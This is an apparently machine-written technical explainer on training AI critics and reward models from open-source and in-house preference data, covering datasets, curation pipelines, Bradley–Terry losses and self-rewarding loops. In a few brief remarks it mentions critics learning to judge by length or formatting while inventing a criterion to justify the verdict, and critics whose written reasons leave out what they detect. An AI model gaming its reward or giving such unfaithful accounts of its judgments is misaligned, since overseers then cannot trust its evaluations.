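# Training an AI critic from open-source and in-house human preference data so that it can run without human labels

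## Human preference data and the critics trained on it

An AI critic is a language model that judges answers written by a language model, often itself. Developers use critics late in training, once a model can write fluent answers but has not yet learned which ones people prefer. People can judge this directly, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often collect a limited number of human judgments, train a critic on them, and have the critic do the rest of the judging.

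Suppose a user asks why leaves turn red in autumn, and a model writes two answers, a short one that is correct and a long one that gets the chemistry wrong. A person marks the short answer as better. From many thousands of such marks on varied questions, a model learns to predict which answer a person would pick. It then writes several answers to each new question, decides which is best and trains on its own decisions. Nobody reviews this second batch, so the training relies on the judgment learned from the first batch carrying over. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which gave its Kimi K2 model a critic of this kind in July 2025, described the starting data as "a mixture of open-source and in-house preference datasets". This description leaves several details unclear, including how much of the data came from people.

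### Pairs, labels and sources

Critics are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the better answer. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a model can still learn from the comparison when both answers are correct or both are wrong. Pairs are popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

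A label is human if a person decided the preference, even with help from software, and AI if a model decided it, even if people later spot-check a sample. AI labels that a person reviews one by one fall in between. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of language models used as judges, describes a project in which GPT-4 wrote the judgments and people then verified and revised them. A reviewer who reads the model's verdict first may be inclined to accept it, so these labels probably carry less independent human judgment than ones a person makes from scratch.

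Price explains much of the interest in AI labels. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and an AI preference costs under a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. This matters for a critic because random errors tend to cancel out over many pairs, but a consistent bias does not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, expertise and disagreement about values among the influences on real human labels.

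Whether preference data is public or in-house is a separate question from who decided its labels. Anyone can download public data. A developer gathers in-house data from contractors, staff or users, and usually keeps it private. The main technical advantage of in-house data is that people can compare answers from the developer's current model, which tends to answer differently from the older models used to build most public datasets.

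Open-source preference data does not always come from humans. UltraFeedback, which Lambert calls the first prominent synthetic preference dataset, is public, but its labels come from AI. A model rated several answers to each prompt, and a simple rule then paired the top-rated answer with a random lower-rated one. HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, has human labels. Some pairs need no judge because one answer to a mathematics problem is right and the other is wrong. The seed data, the labelled data that trains a critic before it starts judging alone, can contain all of these. A developer who downloads a few public datasets may therefore train the critic to reproduce another model's preferences.

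### From pairs to a training signal

Three training methods recur throughout this field.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with finished answers, making each token of those answers more probable. The objective is the same as in pretraining on raw text, except that the error is measured only on the answer. A critic can learn the same way, with a written judgment in place of the answer.

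In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the optimiser makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Many set-ups add a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the starting model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen reference copy of the model. Standard DPO learns from stored answers, whereas reinforcement learning uses answers the model generates during training.

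Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, and a preference pair supplies only an ordering. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 differ by 1.0, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a judge prefers the first answer. During training, the loss on a pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the labelled winner. If the label favours the first answer, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If it favours the second, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and the gradient with respect to the scores is about 2.7 times as large. Training repeats this over the whole set until the scores fit the labels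 as well as they can.

Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same 73% as scores of 2.0 and 1.0. Adding a constant to every score under one prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, so the pairs can't be used to tell whether a 2.0 on one question is better than a 1.0 on another. Giving each answer a single score also assumes that people's judgments have a consistent order, which they may not. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can fit all three preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that using this model doesn't imply that human values are literally scalar. The model is a convenient way to turn comparisons into something an optimiser can use.

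### Critics that score and critics that write

A scalar reward model applies the formula directly. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number, and train it with the loss above. It gives no reasons. A generative reward model reads the prompt and both answers, writes out an evaluation, and ends with a verdict such as "A" or "B". Its basic training loss has the same shape: if it puts 73% on the letter that matches the label, the loss is again 0.31. "Critic" here covers both kinds, and "judge" means the same thing. (Reinforcement-learning texts also use "critic" for a model that predicts future reward during training, which is something else.)

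Many generative critics work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Lambert reproduces one for a prompt in which a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. It includes a hard rule that the answer must give exactly five artifacts and a softer principle that the language should stimulate curiosity. A critic can also write the rubric by comparing the answers. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that first lists the differences between two answers and separates those that matter from those that do not. It then turns the ones that matter into a rubric, judges both answers on each criterion and picks a winner. They worried that a critic rewarded only for correct verdicts would learn to judge by length or formatting and then generate a plausible criterion to justify its choice.

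A verifiable reward does not require a critic's judgment. If the question asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a program extracts the final answer and checks that it equals 77. If the task is to write a function, unit tests check the code. Developers need critics for qualities that a program can't check this way, such as whether a letter is sympathetic or an explanation is clear.

Researchers still disagree about whether a critic works better when it outputs a score or writes a judgment. According to *CAMEL* (2026), scalar models take little compute and are stable but opaque, while generative models, which write judgments, are somewhat transparent but use more compute with every token. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the accuracy of the two by training one model of each kind on the same preference data, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The generative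 model ranked answers significantly better on two benchmarks. The comparison is not quite even, because the generative model could also learn from human-written reasons in the dataset.

Most of that advantage disappeared when Wang and colleagues used the two models as rewards in reinforcement learning. A generative critic's reward is usually the probability it assigns to its verdict. After long reasoning, however, that probability tends to be nearly 0 or 1, so a slightly better answer gets the same reward as a vastly better one. Wang and colleagues instead used the critic only to compare answers. They rewarded each answer by the number of rival answers it beat, and when the verdicts formed a cycle, they dropped those with the least support across repeated votes. The trained model scored 41.3% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, up from 35.8% with probability-based rewards.

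Other evidence favours scalar models. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that scalar models such as Skywork-Reward and Nemotron-Reward dominate the two standard tests, RewardBench and RM-Bench, and Lambert likewise writes that generative models tend to trail on such tests. Chen and colleagues claim that their 8-billion-parameter generative critic beats the best scalar model in their comparison, ArmoRM, by 81.1% to 79.1% on average over both tests. But ArmoRM is ahead on RewardBench, 90.4% to 86.1%, so the critic's lead comes entirely from RM-Bench, which tests whether judges are swayed by style. The comparison also leaves out Skywork-Reward and Nemotron-Reward. The results are good evidence that written comparison helps critics resist stylistic distraction, but they only weakly support the claim that generative critics are now the best overall.

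### How models took over part of the judging

The first reward models for language models learned entirely from human labels, typically tens of thousands of them. Crowdworkers compared answers, and a scalar reward model learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trained the chatbot using the reward model's scores, so no person scored its answers during this stage.

In self-critique, the model being trained also critiques its own answers. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) built a training loop on this idea, and OpenAI studied a more modest version in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models on human demonstrations of both summarising some aspect of a passage and pointing out flaws in such summaries. In one example, the passage is a story about a quiet king, and the story's last words reveal that he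 is a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the setting is a video game.

Labelers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers who worked alone. To check whether they were just accepting bad objections, the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw known in advance. Labelers with assistance caught the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without it. The model's critiques were still substantially less helpful than human ones. Larger models were better at criticising their own work, even though the flaws in it were harder to find. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them. A critic's written reasons may therefore leave out part of what it detects. This did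 limited harm in these experiments because people read the critiques and made the final judgment.

Later in 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but used only AI labels for harmlessness. In the first stage, a model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each reply against a written principle, and rewrote it. For example, when asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, the model first named an app for doing so. It then criticised this as an invasion of privacy and rewrote the reply to advise against it. Supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten replies produced the starting model for the second stage.

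In that second stage, the model wrote two replies to each provocative prompt, and a separate feedback model chose the less harmful one according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The team mixed 182,831 of these AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so about 57% of the labels came from a model. They trained a single preference model, in effect a scalar reward model, on the mixture and used it to supply the reward. The AI labels were the feedback model's probabilities, which worked much better than labels of 0 or 1. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities clustered near 0% and 100%, and the team had to limit them to between 40% and 60%. Wang and colleagues described this collapse four years later.

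Crowdworkers judged the resulting models significantly more harmless than models trained on human labels for harm. The human-label models scored lower partly because they had learned to be evasive. The workers who produced their labels had followed instructions that tended to reward evasive replies, while the workers in the new test were told to prefer replies that engaged with the question. Too much training also made the new models worse, and they began to include "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in their replies to most provocative prompts.

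The feedback model in the main version of Constitutional AI was not trained on preference data. Its standard of harmlessness came from the principles and a few worked examples, and could be changed by rewriting a sentence. A critic trained on seed data instead learns its standard from the preference pairs in that data. Bai and colleagues saw this as a weakness of large label sets, even public ones, because nobody can feasibly read tens of thousands of comparisons and summarise their combined effect.

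## Assembling and cleaning the mixture of public and in-house data

With label sets this large, a developer controls what a critic learns mostly by choosing the sources, checking who labeled them, and weighting each source. Public data is cheap and covers many subjects, but its labels vary in origin and quality. In-house data is slow and expensive to collect, but it fits the developer's own model and the requests that model receives.

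Contractors on OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, spent about ten minutes on each comparison. At that rate, 20,000 comparisons take roughly 3,300 hours. Five of the 56 contractors produced about half of the data, so the labels may largely reflect the taste of a few people.

Even screened contractors often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 labelers after a screening test, and that they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The figure for WebGPT was 73%. This disagreement limits how often a critic can agree with human labels it has not seen in training, which is called held-out agreement. For example, if each labeler independently picks the majority's choice 84% of the time, two labelers will agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of comparisons. A critic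 that always predicted the majority's choice would then match any one labeler only 84% of the time.

*Llama 2* (2023) gives a rough idea of how much it helps to train on in-house data that closely fits the task. Meta tested several judges on comparisons between its own chatbot's answers. The public Open Assistant reward model agreed with 67.7% of the labels in Anthropic's public helpfulness data but only 53.8% of Meta's helpfulness labels, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 agreed with 58.6% of Meta's labels, and Meta's own reward model with 63.2%. Many of Meta's pairs were close calls. Its model agreed with 80.7% of the labels when the labeler had marked one answer as significantly better, and with 54.7% when the difference was negligible. The difficulty of the pairs does not explain the lead of Meta's model, because Meta tested every judge on the same pairs. Its model had the advantage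 of training on the same kind of answers, labeled under the same guidelines.

Keeping that advantage requires new data as the chatbot changes. Meta's researchers warned that a reward model quickly loses accuracy when the chatbot starts to answer differently, so they collected new comparisons from its latest version before each round of tuning.

### The main public datasets

The two oldest sets in wide use rely on people who worked with little supervision. For HH-RLHF ("HH" stands for "helpful" and "harmless"), Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide what those two words meant. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic assessed workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and did not check whether their choices agreed. The workforce also changed during the project. The labels therefore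 follow no single written standard. For *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues relied on volunteers, who wrote conversations in 35 languages and rated the messages.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* with ratings from GPT-4 instead of people. They collected four answers to each prompt from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 then scored all four together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a written reason for each score. But GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that it tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. They add that its accuracy as a judge, 86.0% on RewardBench, limits the quality of any dataset it labels.

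For its own dataset, the NVIDIA team went back to human annotators but supervised them closely. Three to five annotators scored each pair from −3 to 3 and gave a short reason. They could search the web but not use language models. People with relevant degrees judged the science questions, and people with software engineering experience judged the code. The team kept the three scores closest to each other and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. Agreement among the remaining scores was very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. But the filter had already removed the worst disagreements, so this number overstates how much people agree on such questions.

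In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K by selecting from other public datasets, to make a small dataset that is strong in mathematics and code.

| Dataset | Size | Who decided the labels | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | About 170,000 pairs | Crowdworkers | Permissive |
| Open Assistant (2023) | 461,292 ratings of 161,443 messages | Over 13,500 volunteers | Permissive |
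| UltraFeedback (2023) | 340,025 pairs | GPT-4 | OpenAI's terms may limit commercial use |
| Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K (2024) | 81,973 pairs | Mostly models | Varies by source; OpenAI's terms may limit commercial use of some pairs |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs, including ties | Over 6,400 paid annotators | CC-BY-4.0, which allows commercial use |

The "mostly" in the Skywork row refers to labelling by models. ArmoRM, itself a scalar reward model, labelled 59,539 of the pairs (73%), and GPT-4 labelled another 8,504. Liu and colleagues list the other two sources as human-labelled: 7,221 pairs from HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, and 6,709 from the safety dataset WildGuardMix.

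The second of these listings is doubtful. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had people label the test portion of WildGuardMix. For the training portion, which went into the Skywork collection, they instructed models to refuse or comply with each prompt and had GPT-4 check the results. People reviewed a sample of 500 items and agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the labels for harmful prompts, 82% for harmful answers and 95% for refusals. The Skywork team then made pairs by rule, preferring a refusal if the prompt was harmful and a helpful answer if it was benign. If these spot-checked AI labels are not counted as human labels, people decided only about 9% of the labels in the collection. *GLiGuard* (2026) still describes the WildGuard training labels as human-annotated.

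Adding human labels to AI labels can raise a reward model's average test accuracy without helping much on unfamiliar data. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on UltraFeedback plus three human-labelled public sets. The second model averaged 71.0% accuracy on four sets of human preferences, compared with 66.8% for the first. But three of the four test sets came from the same datasets as the added training pairs, and the extra data taught the model the preferences of those datasets. On the fourth, WebGPT, which neither model had trained on, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%.

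### How Llama 2 and Skywork-Reward chose their mixtures

In 2023, Meta trained its first reward models on public comparisons while its own labelers delivered new ones in weekly batches. By the end it had about 2.9 million comparisons, of which 1.42 million were its own. More than a million of the public ones came from the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

Meta's researchers wanted to predict preferences about their own chatbot's answers, but they kept the public data because they saw no harm from it and thought its variety might make the reward model harder to exploit. They did limit its share of the mixture. Because helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, they trained a separate reward model for each. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus an equal amount of data drawn from Meta's safety data and the public sets. The safety model's mixture was 90%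 Meta safety data and Anthropic harmlessness data, and 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe, which have to be judged on something other than safety.

In 2024 the Skywork team started with a pool of about 378,000 public pairs and kept fewer than a quarter. The Magpie datasets, in which models write both the questions and the answers, made up 93% of the pool and could have outweighed the other data. The team ranked these pairs by ArmoRM's scores and kept the top 30% in mathematics and in code, and the top 10% of the rest. ArmoRM often rated answers from an 8-billion-parameter model above those from 70-billion-parameter models. The team attributed this to bias and subtracted a hand-chosen 0.1 from the smaller model's scores.

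Safety data needed a different filter because adding the difficult WildGuard pairs damaged the reward model's general judgment more than it improved safety. The team kept only the safety pairs that an earlier version of the model judged correctly, which improved safety with almost no loss of performance elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues tested their data selection by training the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets. The model scored 86.9% on RewardBench with an older public mixture of 700,000 pairs, 91.8% with the full pool of 378,000 pairs, and 92.5% with the final selection. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing different sources, while selecting among their pairs added 0.7 points.

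High RewardBench scores turned out to be a poor guide to performance on newer tests. In a later paper, the team compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring above 90 on RewardBench did not consistently beat those scoring around 80 on the newer tests. Sixteen of the top 20 models used the same base model or very similar training data.

### Skywork-Reward-V2, step by step

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried a larger design in that later paper, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, but first checked whether a developer could just pool all the public data. They trained a reward model on each popular public dataset and another on all of them together. Despite its much larger training set, the combined model averaged 68.9 over seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

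The team then gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. More than 99% of the pairs contain text written by a model. The prompts and answers were all public, and the in-house data consisted of new human labels on some of them. The team called a label "gold" if a person decided it and "silver" if a language model did.

Before anyone labelled a pair in the first stage, language models attached five notes to it: the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what qualities a user would want, and a guideline for judging this particular pair. The team started with the cleaned 2024 Skywork collection, which people and models relabelled. It then repeated the following steps eight times:

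1. Train a scalar reward model on the silver pairs and keep the version that agrees best with the gold labels.
2. Find the gold pairs that this model gets wrong or is unsure about, and retrieve similar pairs from the public pool.
3. Show each retrieved pair to several language models, along with similar gold pairs and their human labels. Ask each model more than once and combine the answers into a silver label.
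4. Add the new human labels to the gold set and the new model labels to the silver set.

A simple rule sets how many pairs to retrieve in the second step. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the correct label of a gold pair. The number of similar pairs, k, is

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.3, it has picked the wrong answer, and the rule retrieves 8 similar pairs. At 0.7 it has picked the right answer without much confidence, and the formula gives 2.4, which rounds up to 3. At 0.95 the formula gives 0.4, which rounds up to 1. The number drops sharply once the model is right, since a probability of 0.51 retrieves only 4 pairs. Labelling effort therefore goes mainly to the kinds of question the model gets wrong, but because of the rounding, even an easy pair retrieves one similar pair.

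This first stage produced about a million pairs. The second stage covered tens of millions and involved no human annotation. The team trained another reward model on the gold labels alone, to stand in for human judgment, and then filtered the remaining public pairs in two ways. One filter kept a pair's existing label if it matched the preference of the best reward model from the first stage. If it didn't match, language models judged the pair again, with gold examples in the prompt. The other filter kept a pair only if its label matched the preference of the gold-trained model and that of either the language models or the best first-stage model. About 26 million pairs remained after filtering.

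People then checked a random sample of the two reward models' decisions. They agreed with 86% of the decisions to keep a label and 92% of the decisions to reverse one. When the team filtered with its two 2024 reward models instead, the figures were 71% and 60%. The human labels from the first stage had improved the automatic filter.

The team trained a scalar reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. Only the second labelling stage runs without people. The team did not test a model that judges its own answers in a loop, so these experiments provide evidence about preparing seed data but little about self-critique. The 8-billion-parameter version of the reward model averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large.

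The number of pairs people labelled appears only in the appendices, and only roughly. According to one appendix, fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification. According to another, fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or 78,000 to 117,000 in total. Reaching 500,000 would have required nearly 13,000 a week, so the true number is probably closer to 100,000, about 0.4% of the 26 million curated pairs. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost between 10 and 70 cents.

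### What the human labels added

The team tested its method by removing parts of it. The first test measured the effect of adding more data, using an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage did not produce a better reward model than the seed data alone. With curated pairs, scores kept rising as the dataset grew, and they rose most in the second stage.

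The next test compared curation methods within the first of the eight iterations. Each time, the team started from the same seed data and added a random sample of public pairs filtered by a different method. Filtering by language models alone improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Human filtering improved it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar gold examples scored 0.9 points higher than plain model labelling. The team lacked the resources to repeat the comparison over the whole process, so these results cover only the first iteration.

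A separate test looked at how people should label. The same annotators worked on three different subsets of pairs, with a similar balance of tasks and difficulty, under three sets of conditions:

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and two answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The above plus the five notes | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

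Before the test, the team had trained a model on each subset and found differences of up to 0.6 points. Differences of that size could explain the 0.4-point gain from unaided labelling, but the 3.2-point gain is too large to be explained this way.

The best human labels depended heavily on machines. Annotators had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. For questions with objective answers, language models had often marked each answer right or wrong before a person read it. These still count as human labels because a person made the final decision, but the benchmark scores cannot show how often annotators accepted a model's mistake.

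The team also relabelled the gold pairs with other methods. People working without language models matched the gold labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. The complete method, which combines models, human curation and retrieved examples, matched 93% and 84%. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the gold labels came from people using tools, so the test favours methods that resemble the one that produced them.

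The strongest case for human labels comes from comparing human-guided filtering with a run that used no human labels in any of its eight iterations. In that run, language models and the best reward model filtered the same pairs without gold examples. The score rose from 71.0 to 74.2, while the human-guided version reached 79.0. When the team also put back rejected pairs with their labels reversed, the human-guided version reached 83.0 and the automatic one 74.5. Liu and colleagues emphasise this larger gap of 8 to 9 points, but about half of it appears only once the reversed pairs are included. Even the smaller gap of almost 5 points is considerable for human labels that cost tens of thousands of dollars at most.

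Models helped build several of the benchmarks behind these scores, so the team also compared its reward models with held-out human judgments. The 8-billion-parameter model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

### A practical order of work

A developer preparing a mixture like the one Moonshot describes for Kimi K2 can avoid most of these problems by working in the following order.

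**Separating human from AI labels.** Each pair needs a record of who or what decided its label, under which guidelines and with which tools. Recording which models wrote the answers and what the licence allows also helps. The WildGuard case shows why a developer should trace each source back to the paper that introduced it. Mixtures often contain other mixtures. For example, *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative critic on 60,000 pairs that come partly from the 2024 Skywork collection, which itself draws on seven earlier datasets. An error in any of those seven can pass into the Skywork collection and then into the critic's training data.

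**Removing duplicates and benchmark overlap.** Public collections often share data, so the same pair can appear several times and be counted each time in training. Skywork-Reward-V2 removed entries that matched another in conversation, preferred answer and rejected answer. That check keeps both entries when two sources contain the same two answers with opposite preference labels. Comparing the answers regardless of order finds these conflicts, which a person can then settle.

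Overlap between training data and benchmarks can make a critic look better than it is. The usual test searches for long word sequences that a training prompt shares with a benchmark prompt. It found 5,402 prompts in the first version of the Skywork collection that overlapped with RewardBench, and cleaning reduced this to 445. Models retrained on the cleaned data scored about half a point higher, so the leak had probably not inflated the original results. The test also flags harmless phrases, and about 23% of the pairs it first flagged in the larger 2025 dataset were false alarms.

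Conflicting labeling guidelines need to be reconciled when human datasets are combined, because they can give opposite labels to the same kind of pair. For example, a response with detailed bomb-making instructions might be preferred under a helpfulness guideline but rejected under a safety one. In early trials, the Skywork team found that reward models trained on opposing preferences tended to rely on superficial features such as formatting. The team did not study this further, but the conflict is a plausible cause, since formatting is one of the few things left to learn when labels contradict each other on substance.

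Old labeling guidelines can also conflict with what a developer now wants. In the Skywork comparison of public datasets, a set built from HH-RLHF's harmlessness data came last. The model trained on it agreed with people on only 41.9% of pairs in a benchmark of everyday preferences, worse than guessing. One likely reason is that labelers following the original instructions tended to favor evasive answers, as Bai and colleagues found with their own harmlessness labels.

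Meta dealt with such conflicts by training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and by excluding safety pairs in which the labeler had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. The Skywork team attached a guideline to each pair. This suits a generative critic particularly well because the guideline can go into its prompt, so the same pair can have different correct verdicts under different guidelines.

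Annotation companies may also use the same scale differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from Scale AI mostly called one answer "better", while those from another company, Translated, more often chose "slightly better" or ended up near a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect a difference in training, though Translated's annotators may also have had easier prompts. These differences do no harm if the critic learns only which answer won. But Meta trained its reward models to score two answers further apart when the labeler expressed a stronger preference. With that method, one company's rating habits would directly affect the scores.

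If a developer doesn't weight the sources, the largest one dominates the mixture. For example, combining the 40,476 human-labelled pairs of HelpSteer3-Preference with the 340,025 AI-labelled pairs of UltraFeedback gives a mixture in which only 11% of the labels are human. To raise this to half, the developer can repeat each human pair about eight times or use only about 40,000 of the UltraFeedback pairs. Meta's researchers found that going through the data more than once could cause overfitting, which is a reason to use fewer AI-labelled pairs instead of repeating the human ones. Their equal split between in-house helpfulness data and everything else is a reasonable starting point, but they chose it after extensive experiments on their own data, so another developer will probably need to adjust it.

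Before training, the developer needs to set aside two sets of human labels, one for choosing the weights and one for the final test. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch it collected. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reserves 10% of HH-RLHF for validation. Public data can fill part of the test set, but the test set should also include answers from the developer's current model, since the critic will judge that model's answers.

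The training and test data should be split by prompt, so that answers to the same prompt don't end up in both sets. The test labels also must not be used anywhere else in the process. The Skywork team used its gold labels to select the best model, find that model's mistakes and guide the language models, so agreement with those labels could no longer serve as an independent test.

A thousand pairs is enough for a rough check. If a critic agrees with the human label on 75% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points, so a one-point improvement after changing the weights may well be noise.

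## Teaching a model to judge from ranked human answers

Most preference pairs in the cleaned mixture record which answer people preferred, but not why. That is enough to train a scalar reward model, but it gives a generative critic no written evaluation to learn from. In the autumn leaves example, the label marks the short answer as better, but nothing in the pair shows that the long answer got the chemistry wrong, so a model could just as well learn that people like short answers.

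When rankings don't include reasons, developers can have a model write evaluations, keep those that agree with the human ranking, and fine-tune the critic on them. They can also use reinforcement learning, rewarding the critic when the verdict in its written evaluation matches the human label. The most expensive option is to have people write down their reasons and train the critic on those. Many recent critics are trained with two of these methods.

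### Fine-tuning on evaluations that agree with people

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University kept only the model-written evaluations that agreed with human rankings. Their model, Llama 2 70B, is several generations old, but the paper is still useful because it describes every step in turning human rankings into a working judge, and later teams reuse much of its method.

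The human data came from the ranked answers in Open Assistant. The team first fine-tuned the base model on 3,200 English prompts with their top-ranked answers. The fine-tuned model could follow instructions, including an instruction to grade an answer.

That model then wrote the training data for the judge. The team gave it other Open Assistant prompts, each with several ranked answers, and had it grade every answer out of five. The grading prompt adds up points:

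1. One point if the answer is relevant, even if it is incomplete.
2. A second if it covers a substantial part of the question.
3. A third if it answers the basics in a useful way.
4. A fourth if it is direct, comprehensive, well organised and clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective.
5. A fifth if it fits the question perfectly, shows expert knowledge and contains nothing superfluous.

The model justifies its total in up to 100 words and then gives the score. With this prompt, which has the model add up points, it agreed with the human ranking on 65.1% of pairs. The same model agreed on only 26.6% with an older prompt that had it choose one of five described grades of quality.

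The team kept evaluations only if the scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. If people ranked answers A, B and C from best to worst, scores of 5, 4 and 2 pass the filter, while scores of 4, 5 and 2 are discarded along with their written justifications. Nobody reads the justifications, so the method assumes that a model that gets the order right probably had sensible reasons. Longer rankings make this assumption safer because they are harder to match by chance. Random scores without ties match a ranking of two answers half the time, but a ranking of three only one time in six.

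Because so many examples scored 4, the team discarded some of those too, leaving 1,630 evaluations for training and 541 for testing. From then on, the model judged answers without human labels. In each round, it wrote four answers to every new prompt, graded each answer three times and averaged the grades. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair unless they tied, and the team trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

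| Stage | Training data added | Agreement with human rankings | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction examples only | 3,200 human answers | 65.1% | Not given |
| Judge examples added | 1,630 filtered evaluations | 78.7% | 9.94% |
| After one round | 3,964 self-labelled pairs | 80.4% | 15.38% |
| After two rounds | 6,942 self-labelled pairs | 81.7% | 20.44% |

The win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge. Answers became more than twice as long over the two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the improvement. In a blind test on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves preferred the later models to the model trained only on instructions, by growing margins.

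Training on the 1,630 evaluations filtered using human rankings improved the model's judging by 13.6 percentage points, and the two later rounds without human labels added 3.0. Even if the test set supplied 541 independent comparisons, the margin of error would be about 3.4 points, so the 3.0-point gain is only suggestive.

The final model agreed with the human ranking on 81.7% of pairs, but it put all the answers to a prompt in the human order only 14.3% of the time. If each prompt had three answers and no ties, that pairwise agreement would mean the model matched the full order at least 45% of the time. The model probably gave many answers the same score, and the pairwise figure seems to exclude those ties.

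The judge examples were essential to the loop. When the team left them out, the model often broke the scoring format or gave nearly everything a 4. Two rounds then produced only 541 and 429 usable pairs, and the resulting models performed far worse.

The experiment relied on more human judgment than these small datasets contain. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained on more than a million human comparisons, wrote the new prompts. Its influence was limited because it wrote none of the answers or scores. The self-rewarding models could probably have replaced it, since they also wrote new prompts successfully in all 30 trial cases. Claude 2, another model trained on preferences, compared answers from successive checkpoints to help determine when to stop each training run.

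The method did little for mathematics. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, suspected that a score for a whole solution was too coarse, and had the model compare individual steps instead. They trained a scoring model on PRM800K, a set of human labels for steps in mathematical solutions, and used it to find good and bad next steps. They then had OpenAI's o1 write comparisons of these steps, and kept only those that agreed with the scoring model and came out the same when the two steps were swapped.

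About 4,700 comparisons passed. Over three rounds, a 72-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 55.9% to 60.6%, whereas with the original method it fell from 57.1% to 55.8%. These averages are noisy, since one of the six tests has only 30 problems. The swap test is still worth copying, because it removes verdicts that depend on which answer comes first.

### Rewarding the right verdict

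Filtering tends to keep the evaluations a model can already write and drop the comparisons it gets wrong, even though it has the most to learn from them. DeepSeek ran into this problem when training DeepSeek-GRM, the critic that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. For each question, this critic writes a set of principles, uses them to criticise the answers, and scores each answer from 1 to 10.

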